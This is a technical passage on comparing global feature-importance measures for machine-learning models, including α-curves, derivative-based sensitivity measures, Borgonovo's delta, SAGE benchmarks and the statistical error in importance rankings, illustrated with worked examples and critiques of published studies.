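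They then average the sizes of the slopes over the $N$ rows in many ways at once:

$$M_\alpha(j) = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x^{(i)}) \right|^{\alpha} \right)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is row $i$. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average. With $\alpha = 2$ it is the root mean square, a common measure of importance for neural networks. Raising $\alpha$ gives more weight to the steepest rows, and in the limit $\alpha = \infty$ only the steepest row counts. Plotting $M_\alpha$ against $\alpha$ gives the feature's *α-curve*, which never falls. Pizarroso and colleagues plot it from 1 to 16 and add the maximum at the end.

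Their main theorem gives each value of $\alpha$ a meaning. Suppose we nudge each row's value of the feature by its own small amount. The largest possible combined change in output, relative to the combined size of the nudges, depends on how we combine them. If we limit each nudge separately and add up the absolute changes in output, every row contributes and the result is proportional to the ordinary average. If we use the sum of squares for both the nudges and the changes, the worst case puts the whole nudge into the steepest row, and the result is the maximum. Other ways of combining them give the values of $\alpha$ in between.

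α-curves work as intended on the model with the switch. The slope for $X_1$ is always 1. The slope for $X_3$ is 5 in 1% of rows and 0 in the rest.

| $\alpha$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_3$ | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5 |

$X_3$ starts at a twentieth of $X_1$ and overtakes it just before $\alpha = 3$. An analyst who saw this crossing would hesitate to delete the feature, and Pizarroso and colleagues intend the curve for this use. The curve doesn't show why the slope varies. They acknowledge that a steep rise may come from an interaction, as it does here, or from a nonlinear effect of the feature alone.

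### The cube root

Their own demonstration uses a different function:

$$Y = X_1^2 + 2X_2 + 0.1\sqrt[3]{X_3}.$$

The dataset has 50,000 rows of normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1, including several that aren't in the formula. Pizarroso and colleagues calculated the slopes and SHAP values from the formula, without training a network, so that modelling errors couldn't affect the comparison.

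SHAP gave $X_3$ far less importance than $X_1$ and $X_2$, and permutation importance closely matched SHAP. The root mean square slope also made $X_3$ look almost irrelevant. But the α-curve for $X_3$ climbed rapidly beyond $\alpha = 4$ and ended above that of $X_2$. Pizarroso and colleagues conclude that in some regions changing $X_3$ causes large changes in the output, far larger than changing $X_2$ does, and that the other methods did not detect this because of how they average.

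Only the first part of this conclusion is right. The slope for $X_3$ is $\frac{1}{30}|X_3|^{-2/3}$, which grows without limit as $X_3$ approaches zero. It exceeds the $X_2$ slope of 2 when $X_3$ is within about 0.002 of zero, which happens in about 86 of the 50,000 rows (0.17 percent). Yet moving $X_3$ across this entire region changes the output by only 0.026, compared with the output's standard deviation of about 2.45.

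Even moving $X_3$ from −3 to 3, nearly its whole range, changes the output by only 0.29, whereas the same move in $X_2$ changes it by 12. $X_3$ accounts for about 0.13 percent of the output variance. Replacing one observed value of $X_3$ with another could not change the output by much more than 0.3 anywhere in the data. The low permutation score therefore correctly reflects a small effect in every row, including the rows where the slope is steep.

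The high end of the α-curve is also unreliable here, because the average of $|X_3|^{-2\alpha/3}$ is infinite once $\alpha$ reaches 1.5. From there on, the curve doesn't estimate any property of the function and the population, but depends on how close to zero the nearest value of $X_3$ happens to lie. The largest slope is above 50 in half of all samples of 50,000 rows and above 1,000 in half of all samples of 5 million rows, although the function is the same. Even the usual derivative-based score, $\alpha = 2$, is infinite in the population and looks small only because the sample is finite.

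The theorem behind α-curves doesn't cover this case, since it assumes a function whose slopes change smoothly everywhere, and the cube root has a vertical tangent at zero. A trained network with smooth units can't have a vertical tangent, so its maximum slope would be finite. But that maximum would reflect how sharply the network rounds off the cube root near zero, which has little to do with the size of the effect. Pizarroso and colleagues warn that outliers can distort the high end of the α-curve and expect the distortion to be marginal and mostly confined to very high values of $\alpha$, but in their own example it accounts for the whole finding.

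### When a steep slope is influence

How much a feature moves the output depends on both the slope and how far the feature can move before the slope changes. In the model with the switch, the slope of 5 holds over the whole range of $X_3$, so an ordinary change in $X_3$ moves the output by several units. The cube root has a much steeper slope, but only over a distance of a few thousandths.

A narrow steep region can still matter if the output differs substantially on either side of it. Suppose a model's output is 0 when a standard normal feature is below 0, rises to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.001, and stays at 1 above that. The slope of 1,000 is confined to a tiny interval, but about half the rows fall on each side of it, so shuffling the feature changes the output in about half of all rows.

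α-curves can miss this feature completely, because they use slopes only at the rows in the dataset. With 500 rows, there is a chance of about 82 percent that none of them lies in the interval, and the whole curve is then zero. So the method can overstate a feature with a negligible effect and overlook one that decides the output. Permutation importance handles both correctly because it moves the feature over realistic distances.

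The slope is the right measure when we care about robustness to small errors, such as when a sensor rounds its readings to the nearest thousandth or someone can tamper with an input only very slightly. Moving $X_3$ by 0.001 across zero changes the output of the cube-root function by 0.016, eight times as much as the same move in $X_2$, but this change is still less than 1 percent of the output's standard deviation.

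### Two real datasets

Pizarroso and colleagues also trained networks on real data. The first, with a single hidden layer of five units, predicted California house prices from 1990 census data, which has one row for each small area. Longitude was among the most important features by average slope. Latitude had a lower average slope but the highest maximum. They suggest this may be because prices differ sharply between nearby blocks to the north and south in some places, perhaps near the beach. SHAP, computed on 1,000 of the rows, ranked the average number of bedrooms first and location near the bottom. Permutation importance gave latitude and longitude negative scores, meaning the network predicted better when their values were shuffled.

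They find the SHAP and permutation results counterintuitive, citing a map where the highest prices cluster around San Francisco and Los Angeles. But the map only shows that location matters for house prices, which doesn't establish that it matters in this network. Averaging can't explain the disagreement, because longitude already ranks high at $\alpha = 1$, which is a plain average. A more likely reason is the difference between output and loss, since a network's output can respond strongly to location without its predictions becoming more accurate.

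The second dataset contains voice recordings from 42 people with early Parkinson's disease. The network had 15 hidden units and predicted the severity of their symptoms. The patient's sex had the highest average slope. Two measures of irregular pitch, absolute jitter and pitch period entropy, were close behind and had overtaken it by $\alpha = 4$. Pizarroso and colleagues suggest that these measures matter most for particular groups of patients, possibly those with certain subtypes of the disease.

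That hypothesis is reasonable, but a crossing of α-curves is weak evidence for it. In the cube-root function, $X_1$ overtakes $X_2$ at $\alpha = 2$ because a parabola gets steeper away from its centre. No special group of rows is involved, and $X_2$ contributes twice as much of the variance as $X_1$. Testing the hypothesis would require identifying the rows with steep slopes and checking whether they belong to patients with something in common. With only 42 people, such a group might consist of one or two patients.

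### Looking behind the average

If an analyst knows which cases might differ, the simplest remedy is to compute the scores separately for them. In the rows where the switch is on, $X_3$ has a permutation importance of 50, compared with 2 for $X_1$. In the other rows, $X_3$ scores 0. Its global score of 0.5 is the average of 50 and 0, weighted by the number of rows in each group. A hospital could do the same for patients who take a particular drug or belong to a small ethnic group, if it has enough of them to estimate a score.

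When the groups are unknown, the distribution of local scores across rows can help identify them. A row's local score is the root mean square change in output when the feature's value in that row is replaced many times with values from other rows. The table compares $X_3$ in the switch model with $X_3$ in the cube-root function.

| | Switch | Cube root |
|---|---|---|
| Largest slope in 50,000 rows | 5 | typically about 50 |
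| Change in output, median row | 0 | 0.13 |
| Change in output, top 1% of rows | 5 or more | 0.16 to 0.19 |

The switch changes the output greatly for a few rows and not at all for most, while the cube root changes it slightly for every row. The switch therefore has the stronger local effect, although the largest slope suggests that the cube root does. The analyst can look at what the most affected rows have in common. A small decision tree trained to predict the size of the change from the features would split on $G$ first. She should check any group she finds this way on new rows, because a search through many possible groups will turn up some by chance.

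One could also report the maximum change in output as a separate score, so that a feature counts as unimportant only if it never changes the output much. This is safer than using the maximum slope, because a steep but tiny step can't make the score large. However, a single unusual row still can. If the features are correlated, that row may be an impossible combination on which the model extrapolates poorly. A high percentile is more stable, but it ignores any effect that occurs only in the rows above the cutoff.

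None of these remedies can find a trigger that is absent from the data, because they only change how much weight existing rows get. The analyst has to supply new inputs. If a column in a table is constant, she can change its value by hand and see whether the predictions change. Sobol indices make this easy because they work with any input distribution she chooses. If she lets the switch be on in half the rows, the total index of $X_3$ rises from 0.20 to 0.93. The new index describes a hypothetical population, so she must report the distribution with it.

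Images have far too many possible patterns to try by hand. Casper and colleagues therefore tested *feature synthesis*, which constructs inputs from scratch to provoke a particular output. One such method adjusts the pixels of a small patch until pasting it into pictures pushes the network towards a chosen class, and a person then tries to recognise what the patch depicts. The seven existing synthesis methods they tested exposed triggers better than the attribution methods had, without needing any image that contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues still saw much room for improvement.

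## How do the rankings compare with those of other global measures?

There are many global measures besides permutation importance, Sobol indices and SAGE. Some average the explanations of single predictions, some average the slopes of the model, and some compare whole distributions of outputs. If two measures rank features differently, one of the scores may contain an error, or the two may measure different things. We can calculate most of the scores exactly for the Ishigami function from the section on Sobol indices, so it shows that measures can disagree without any error.

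### Averages of SHAP values and slopes

The *mean absolute SHAP value* of a feature is $\mathbb{E}[|\phi_j(X)|]$, where $\phi_j(x)$ is the feature's SHAP value for row $x$, its Shapley share of that prediction. The absolute value keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling. The score is computed from the model's output, without using the true outcomes. For the earlier model that adds a noise feature to the right answer, the signal and the noise both have a score of 1. Covert and colleagues call this use of SHAP a heuristic because the score isn't directly linked to predictive performance.

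The *mean squared derivative* is the average squared slope of the output with respect to the feature:

$$\nu_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(X)\right)^2\right].$$

Sobol and Kucherenko proposed the derivative-based global sensitivity measure in 2009. It is the square of the root mean square slope, which appeared in the last section as one point on the α-curve. The table shows both measures for the Ishigami function, next to two from the earlier section.

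| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 0.558 | 0.442 | 0.244 | $X_1, X_2, X_3$ |
| Shapley effect | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.122 | $X_2, X_1, X_3$ |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1.88 | 2.23 | 0.66 | $X_2, X_1, X_3$ |
| Mean squared derivative | 7.7 | 24.5 | 11.0 | $X_2, X_3, X_1$ |

$X_1$ ranks first by the total index but last by the mean squared derivative, because the derivative measure depends on how steeply the output changes. As $X_2$ crosses its range, its term completes two full waves, while $\sin X_1$ completes one. A wave of the same height but twice the frequency has the same variance and four times the mean squared slope. $X_3$ ranks higher by the derivative measure than by the total index because $X_3^4$ is very steep near the ends of the range.

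If a model has learned this function perfectly, permutation importance ranks the features in the same order as the total index, and SAGE ranks them in the same order as the Shapley effect. All these scores are exact, so the rankings would still differ with more data or better software.

### A bound that works in one direction

Although the two rankings can differ, the mean squared derivative does limit the total Sobol index. Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, review the inequality, which Sobol and Kucherenko proved for independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1:

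$$T_j \le \frac{1}{\pi^2}\,\frac{\nu_j}{\text{Var}(f)}.$$

The bound comes from treating the output as a curve in $X_j$ alone, with all the other features held fixed. On an interval of length 1, the variance of a curve is at most $1/\pi^2$ times its mean squared slope. Averaging over the other features turns the variance into the numerator of the total index and the mean squared slope into $\nu_j$.

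Half a period of a cosine reaches the bound exactly, and a straight line comes close, with a variance of $1/12$ of its squared slope compared with the limit of about $1/10$. If a feature's mean squared derivative is a tenth of the output variance, its total index can't exceed about 1 percent, whatever interactions it takes part in. Analysts can therefore use slopes, which take little computation for a neural network, to identify unimportant features to discard.

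A large mean squared derivative, on the other hand, guarantees nothing. Suppose that

$$f(X) = X_1 + 0.01 \sin(200\pi X_2),$$

with both features uniform between 0 and 1. The second term is a ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.01 from its average.

| Feature | Mean squared derivative | Upper bound on the total index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9994 |
| $X_2$ | 19.7 | 24 | 0.0006 |

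The mean squared derivative ranks $X_2$ far above $X_1$, though $X_2$ accounts for less than a thousandth of the variance. The resulting bound on $X_2$'s total index is 24, which is correct but useless because no total index exceeds 1. Making the ripple ten times as fast would multiply the mean squared derivative by 100 and leave the total index unchanged. The Ishigami function has the same problem in a milder form, with bounds of 2.2, 7.1 and 3.2 for its three features. These features have a range of $2\pi$, which changes the constant in the bound from $1/\pi^2$ to 4.

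Slopes also depend on units. If we record a distance in metres instead of kilometres, the slope falls by a factor of 1,000 and the mean squared derivative by a factor of a million. The bound corrects for this because its constant grows with the square of the range, but a ranking by $\nu_j$ alone makes sense only for features on a common scale. Duan and Ökten also give a formula for the constant under other distributions. For a standard normal feature, the formula gives about 6.3, although the best possible constant is 1.

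The guarantee also requires a model without jumps. Suppose the output is 0 when a feature is below one half and 1 when it is above. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, yet the feature completely determines the output. Standard neural networks have no such jumps before the final decision, but the output of a decision tree changes only through jumps.

### Derivative-based Shapley values

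Duan and Ökten's own measure applies the Shapley formula to slopes. Write $\partial_j f$ for the slope with respect to feature $j$. They define the importance of a group as the sum of $|\mathbb{E}[\partial_i f\,\partial_j f]|$ over all pairs of features in the group, including each feature paired with itself. The Shapley value then simplifies to

$$\phi_j^{\text{der}} = \nu_j + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} \left|\mathbb{E}[\partial_i f\,\partial_j f]\right|.$$

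The computation is fast because it doesn't require a search through feature sets. The second term doesn't capture interactions between pairs of features, although Duan and Ökten say it does and present this as an advantage over the plain mean squared derivative. In the sum $X_1 + X_2$, both slopes are always 1, so the term is positive even though the features don't interact. In the product $X_1X_2$ of two independent features with mean 0, the slopes are $X_2$ and $X_1$, and the average of their product is zero, so the term is zero even though the features interact. The term is also zero for every pair in the Ishigami function, in which $X_1$ and $X_3$ interact. Detecting an interaction requires the mixed second derivative, which measures how the slope for one feature changes with the other.

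In practice, the extra term raises the scores of minor features. In the model $X_1 + 0.1X_2$, the second feature has 1 percent of the total by mean squared derivative and 5.4 percent by the derivative-based Shapley value. Duan and Ökten tested their measure on a model of HIV infection with 27 inputs. A cell death rate scored less than 5 percent by a slope-based measure without the extra term and more than 5 percent by theirs, a difference that this effect alone could produce. Some researchers fix inputs that score below 5 percent, so the choice of measure would determine whether they fix this one.

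They also compared their measure with SHAP on the Boston housing data, using 489 districts and eight features. For a support vector regression, both methods ranked the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents highest. The methods disagreed about third and fourth place when KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling, took its replacement values from 50 rows. The disagreement disappeared with 490 rows, so it came from estimation error in the SHAP values.

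The two measures also disagreed for a model made of boosted trees. KernelSHAP ranked the share of lower-status residents first, while the derivative-based measure ranked it third. The derivative-based measure also gave almost no importance to the distance from employment centres, whereas KernelSHAP gave it a non-negligible amount. The slopes used in the derivative-based measure are suspect, so the disagreement may not mean that the two measures capture different properties of this model. Duan and Ökten estimated each slope by moving a feature by one millionth, and a tree's output changes only if the move crosses one of its thresholds. If a feature is spread evenly over a range of length 1, the chance that any of their 10,000 rows crosses a given threshold is about 1 percent. When a row does cross one, the estimated slope is enormous. The derivative-based ranking may therefore depend mostly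 on which few thresholds the sample happened to cross, and adding rows to KernelSHAP couldn't correct that.

### Comparing whole distributions

Variance is only one way to describe how much an output varies. *Borgonovo's delta* instead compares the output's whole distribution before and after we learn a feature's value. Let $p(y)$ be the density of the model's output and $p(y \mid X_j)$ its density when $X_j$ is known. Then

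$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\int \left| p(y) - p(y \mid X_j) \right| dy\right].$$

The integral is the area between the two density curves. Delta is 0 if knowing the feature never changes the output's distribution, and it is at most 1. Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, note that delta stays the same under any transformation of the output that preserves the order of the rows. So, as with the Cramér–von Mises index, delta is the same whether we score a classifier's logits or its probabilities.

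Delta can detect an effect that the first-order Sobol index misses. Suppose the output is $SX$, where $X$ is standard normal and $S$ is independently 1 or 3 with equal probability. The average output is zero for both values of $S$, so the first-order index of $S$ is 0. But the output is more widely spread when $S$ is 3, and delta is 0.24. The total index, 0.2, also detects the effect of $S$.

However, neither delta nor the total index can safely replace the other. Delta conditions on one feature at a time, just like the first-order index, so it can miss interactions. Suppose the output is the product of two coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$. Knowing either flip still leaves the output equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. If we replace the densities in delta's formula with probabilities, both flips have a delta of 0, while their total indices are 1.

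### The SAGE benchmark of 2020

The examples so far compare definitions. To compare measures on trained models, Covert and colleagues used five datasets: bank marketing calls, hourly bicycle rentals, credit applications, breast cancer subtypes and handwritten digits. The models were boosted trees for the first three, a logistic regression for the cancer data and a neural network with two layers of 256 units for the digits. The test had four steps:

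1. Compute each feature's importance for the full model.
2. Choose a set size at random, then choose a random set of features of that size. Repeat this 5,000 times, or 1,500 times for the digits.
3. Train a new model on each set and measure its performance.
4. Correlate the performance of the new models with the total importance of their features.

One comparison covered SAGE, computed by marginal sampling, and four simpler scores. These included ablation, which is another name for LOCO; mean replacement, which sets a feature to its average; and the univariate score, which is the performance of a model trained on one feature alone. Mean replacement was not used for the bank and credit data.

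| Dataset | SAGE | Permutation | Mean replacement | Ablation | Univariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (16 features) | 0.9937 | 0.9918 | – | 0.9779 | 0.9666 |
| Bicycles (12) | 0.9815 | 0.9798 | 0.9798 | 0.9651 | 0.9587 |
| Credit (20) | 0.9565 | 0.9571 | – | 0.2621 | 0.9542 |
| Cancer (50) | 0.8611 | 0.8581 | 0.8490 | −0.0371 | 0.8718 |
| Digits (784) | 0.4868 | 0.4855 | 0.4824 | −0.4536 | 0.4865 |

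SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets. Permutation importance scored 0.0006 higher on the credit data, but that difference means little with a test set of 100 applicants. On the cancer data, the univariate score's correlation was about 0.01 higher than SAGE's. Every method except ablation was close to the best on every dataset. Covert and colleagues claim only that SAGE was the best or nearly the best on each one.

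Correlations above 0.95 are weaker evidence for these measures than they seem, because the design makes high values easy to reach. Larger sets have a higher total importance, and models trained on them usually perform better. Suppose that a dataset has 20 features, of which ten are equally useful and ten are useless, and that the useful ones contribute separately. If we give all 20 features the same score, the total importance of a set depends only on its size, but its correlation with performance is still 0.96, about the same as SAGE's on the credit data.

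Ablation does poorly because neighbouring pixels are redundant. Retraining without one of the 784 pixels hardly changes the loss, so the scores mostly reflect random variation between training runs. If these scores average slightly below zero, larger sets of pixels have lower total importance, which would explain the negative correlation. An informative pixel can rank low here because of both redundancy and estimation error.

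In a second test, on the digits alone, Covert and colleagues trained new networks on either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels. A good ranking should lead to high accuracy with the highest-ranked pixels and low accuracy with the lowest-ranked. SAGE was the most effective at finding important pixels. The univariate score was best at finding unimportant ones, and SAGE also did well, but most of the other scores failed. One likely reason is that mean replacement, like permutation, gave many central pixels negative scores, so a network trained on the "least important" pixels would have received some of the most informative ones.

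Neither test included Sobol indices, Shapley effects or mean absolute SHAP values, so the benchmark doesn't show how SAGE compares with measures based on the model's output.

### Rank agreement in later studies

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) does include output-based scores in its comparison. It extends the decomposition behind the Sobol indices to correlated features by requiring the part for each group of features to be uncorrelated with every function of fewer features from that group. It scores each feature by the average absolute size of its main effect, the part of the output that depends on that feature alone, and compares the ranking with that of mean absolute SHAP values. The comparison covers five datasets, with boosted trees and a neural network trained on each. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

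| Dataset | Trees, TreeSHAP | Network, KernelSHAP | Network, DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| California housing | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Census income | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Electrical grid | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Diabetes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

(TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP are ways to compute SHAP values quickly for trees and for neural networks.)

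The lowest value, 0.76, is due to one feature, which appears to be the day of the week, judging by the order in which the paper lists the features. Its share of the total is 1.5 percent by main effect and 9.9 percent by SHAP, which moves it from seventh place to third and pushes four other features down one place each. A plausible explanation is that the day of the week interacts with the hour, since SHAP values include a share of interactions and main effects don't. Commuters rent bicycles at eight in the morning on weekdays but not on Sundays, while the daily averages may be similar. Someone who treated the main effect as the whole influence of the day of the week would underestimate its influence on the model's output.

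The rank correlation of 0.89 for the electrical grid has a different cause. The main effects and KernelSHAP sort the twelve inputs into the same three groups of four, with scores of about 12 to 14 percent, 11 to 12 percent and at most about 1 percent. The rankings differ only within these groups, where the scores are nearly tied, so the rank correlation makes the difference look bigger than it is. The next section explains how to judge such ties.

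Rank correlations can also hide differences. For the California housing network, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP rank all eight features identically, but latitude and longitude together account for 52 percent of the total importance according to KernelSHAP and 75 percent according to DeepSHAP. Both methods estimate SHAP values for the same network, so a gap this large suggests that at least one is inaccurate. Location ranks high here, but in the last section it ranked near the bottom by SHAP for a network with only five hidden units, trained on data about the same region. Both rankings use SHAP, so the difference must come from the models or the accuracy of the estimates.

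In these results, main effects and mean absolute SHAP values often rank features alike, but the test conditions made agreement more likely. Both scores describe the model's output and average absolute values, and the models were close to additive. Ferrere and colleagues reconstructed at least 85 percent of every model's output variance from main effects and pairs. They caution that agreement doesn't show that either explanation is accurate. The comparison also leaves out permutation importance, total Sobol indices and SAGE.

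*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* compares permutation and SAGE scores on simulated and real data, using models that include boosted trees, random forests and neural networks. It reports that ordinary and conditional permutation can rank features differently, although both replace a feature's values at random, and that marginal and conditional SAGE can also disagree, although both average features out. The paper argues for classifying measures by the quantity they estimate instead of the technique they use, and finds that this classification matches the observed rankings better. This fits the earlier example of height and weight, where conditional averaging and refitting both gave weight a score of 0.45, and conditional replacement gave exactly twice that.

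### Gradients in neural networks

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested explanation methods on networks whose training data came from known formulas. In one simulation, with 12 features that had weak, medium or strong effects, they correlated each method's scores for individual rows with the true effects in those rows. Across 200 networks, methods based on Shapley values did best. For numerical features, plain gradients had correlations scattered around zero.

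In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome. For each of 1,000 test rows, Koenen and Wright took the 10 features with the largest absolute scores and counted how many were relevant. On average over 500 repetitions, gradients separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when the effects were linear, even with little training data. DeepSHAP did better than gradients when the effects were nonlinear and the training set was large.

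A method can fail one test and pass the other because the tests measure different things. Suppose a network has learned $X_1 + 0.1X_2$, where the features are independent and standard normal and the small second term is a training error. The slopes are 1 and 0.1 in every row, so they always rank $X_1$ first, but they can't track how much $X_1$ contributes to a particular prediction, because that contribution changes from row to row. The SHAP values are $x_1$ and $0.1x_2$, which are the correct contributions, but they rank $X_2$ first in about 6 percent of rows, those in which $X_1$ is near its average. Averaging absolute SHAP values over all rows before ranking removes this problem. The second simulation ranked features row by row, so it understates how well SHAP works as a global measure.

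Koenen and Wright attribute most of the disagreement among explanation methods to the choice of reference input. In one of their examples, two features have the same coefficient, 1, and the same variance, 1, but their means are 0 and 2. Both have a mean absolute contribution of 0.80 when the reference is the average row. When the reference is a row of zeros, the second feature's contribution is 2.02, because the method includes the feature's average level. Both values are calculated correctly, but in a global ranking the zero reference makes one of two equally influential features look 2.5 times as important as the other, only because its mean is 2 instead of 0.

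The simulations don't include correlated features or interactions, which cause the most trouble for global measures. They also don't test permutation importance, Sobol indices or SAGE.

Sadeghi and Matwin tested Sobol indices on a neural network, together with delta, the mean squared derivative and several other measures. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, ranked the pixels by each measure and checked how well the top 84 pixels, the top 184 and so on identified the digits. The total Sobol index did well, as did the Morris method, which moves one feature at a time by a sizeable step. The mean squared derivative gave inconsistent results. We would expect this from the ripple example, but the study is too weak to confirm it. Sadeghi and Matwin trained only one network, reported no repetitions and used sample sizes ranging from 50 for Morris to 1,000 for delta and the mean squared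 derivative. They also chose these sizes by a search that took performance into account. The differences could therefore reflect sampling error or tuning instead of the measures themselves.

### Is retraining a fair test?

Covert and colleagues judged rankings by training new models on selected features. This is the right test for someone deciding which measurements to collect, because she will train a new model on the features she keeps. Even then, which ranking performs best can depend on how many features she keeps.

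In the earlier example of ten identical sensors, the signal has variance 1 and the independent feature $W$ contributes 0.25. Permutation importance, SAGE and LOCO all rank $W$ above every sensor, while the univariate score ranks it below them all. The table shows how much the loss falls, compared with a constant prediction, when we train a new model on the top-ranked features.

| Features kept | Best possible | Univariate ranking | Permutation, SAGE or LOCO ranking |
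|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

The univariate ranking performs best when we keep only the top-ranked feature, but worse than the others when we keep two or more, because it places every sensor above $W$. It is also best if we keep only the *lowest*-ranked feature and want poor performance, since that feature is $W$, with a gain of 0.25, while the other rankings leave a sensor, with a gain of 1. On the digits, too, SAGE was best at finding important pixels and the univariate score was best at finding unimportant ones, possibly because of redundancy among the pixels.

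The correlation test also suits SAGE better than the other measures. SAGE values, unlike permutation scores, are designed so that their sum approximates the predictive value of a feature set, which is nearly what the test measures. The main differences are that the test retrains the model and gives different weights to sets of different sizes. Given this advantage, SAGE's lead over permutation importance is small, at most 0.003 on any dataset.

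Retraining is the wrong test for measures of the output, because someone auditing a network already in use needs to know how much that network's output depends on a feature, and can't learn this from a newly trained one. In the earlier model that adds a noise feature to the right answer, retraining without that feature improves performance. By this test, its total Sobol index of 0.5 would be a mistake, even though the model's output does depend on the noise.

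We could instead keep the network and change its inputs. Koenen and Wright list several ways researchers do this to evaluate explanations, including setting features to a fixed value and drawing them conditionally on the others. They add that such evaluation methods have given inconsistent results. This is to be expected, because each method removes features in a particular way and records a particular quantity, as an importance measure does. A test that shuffles columns and records the loss would favour permutation importance, just as the benchmark favours SAGE.

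Simulated data with a known formula only partly avoid this circularity. As the ten-feature simulation showed, researchers can agree on the formula and still disagree about whether a feature should lose credit for information it shares with other features. They cannot resolve that disagreement by running a simulation.

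## How much of a low score is estimation error?

We could calculate most of the scores in the earlier sections exactly because we knew the formula and the distribution of the features. An analyst usually has only a limited number of random draws and data rows, and a network that may not have learned the feature's effect. Any of these three problems can bring a sizeable score close to zero, and reducing one doesn't reduce the other two.

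### Too few random draws

A feature's estimated SAGE value is its average credit over $n$ passes of the sampling algorithm. If the credits have a standard deviation of $\sigma_j$, the estimate has a standard error of $\sigma_j/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many passes. In the example of four people, weight's credit ranges from −1.25 to 9.75, depending on the person and the order of the features. The average is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 3.55, so the standard error is still 0.36 after 100 passes.

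Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when

$$\max_j \frac{\sigma_j}{\sqrt{n}} < t\left(\max_j \hat{\phi}_j - \min_j \hat{\phi}_j\right),$$

with $t = 0.01$, for example. This rule suits the top of the ranking better than the bottom. If the scores range from 0 to 1, the algorithm may stop with a standard error of almost 0.01. A feature whose true value is 0.01 then has about a one in six chance of a negative estimate. The rule also breaks down when all the features are equally important, because the range on the right then consists only of noise. Height and weight both have a SAGE value of 2.25, so the algorithm would practically never stop.

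Extra passes don't remove all sampling error. At each step the algorithm averages the predictions over $m$ sets of replacement values, and this average retains $1/m$ of the predictions' variance, which raises the squared error. Covert and colleagues' proof of convergence therefore requires $m$ to grow as well as $n$. If the replacement values are drawn from the marginal distribution, with a new draw at every step, the estimate for an unused feature converges to $-\text{Var}(f)/(dm)$ instead of zero. With ten features and ten sets of replacement values, that is −1 percent of the output variance.

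The standard errors also give confidence intervals, but these describe one fixed model and one dataset. They don't account for which people were in the data, or for whether another model would have used weight differently. For the four people, we can go through every combination of person and order, so there is no sampling error and the interval has zero width. Yet if we keep the model and the replacement values but don't score the tallest person, weight's SAGE value falls from 2.25 to 0.5.

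Small first-order Sobol indices are hard to estimate for a related reason. The estimator is a covariance between pairs of outputs that share only the feature of interest. When the true covariance is zero, the estimate is negative about half the time. The third input of the Ishigami function has a first-order index of exactly zero, and its estimate has a standard error of about $1.4/\sqrt{N}$. With 1,000 rows that is 0.04, so an estimate of −0.04 would not be unusual, and a true index of 0.02 could not be distinguished from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes about 74,000 rows.

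The total index is easier to estimate because the column-swap estimator averages squared differences, so the estimate can't be negative and is exactly zero for a feature that the model ignores. The total index can also be estimated by subtracting from 1 the estimated share of variance that all the other features explain. For a minor feature, that share is close to 1, so estimation error can make the result negative.

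### Too few data rows

The drug level $X_3$ affects the output only in the 1 percent of rows where a switch is on. Its permutation importance is 0.5. In a test set of 100 rows, there is a 37 percent chance that the switch is never on, in which case $X_3$ scores exactly zero however many times we shuffle it. With 1,000 rows, the standard error is still about 0.19, even if we average over all possible shuffles.

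Goldwasser and Hooker developed a test of whether an observed ranking is correct. It treats the scores as independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known standard errors $s_j$. The top feature needs special treatment, since it may owe its position partly to luck. The test therefore asks how surprising its lead would be *given* that it came first. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the test amounts to checking that

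$$\frac{\hat{\phi}_1 - \hat{\phi}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}} > z_{1-\alpha/2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated probability of error and the right-hand side is 1.96 for $\alpha = 0.05$. If the first rank passes, the procedure tests the second against everything below it, and continues until a rank fails. All the ranks it has verified are then correct with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$. A variant tests the set of the top $K$ features without regard to their order. When that set passes, an analyst can be confident that every other feature scores lower than those $K$, but not that any of them scores zero.

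Separating close scores takes many samples. If the contributions to each score have a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.1 between two features requires about 770 samples per feature, and a gap of 0.01 requires about 77,000. The analyst cannot simply keep sampling until the test passes, because repeated testing raises the error rate. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest either using a stricter test that remains valid however often it is repeated, or discarding the two features' samples and drawing a new, larger set.

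They tried the methods on neural network classifiers for five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 repetitions per input. The error rate never exceeded the tolerated level. But on a dataset of German credit applications, the test could not verify even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at $\alpha = 0.05$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the median number of verified ranks was two. The stricter repeated test failed to verify the order of the top five features in nine of ten settings.

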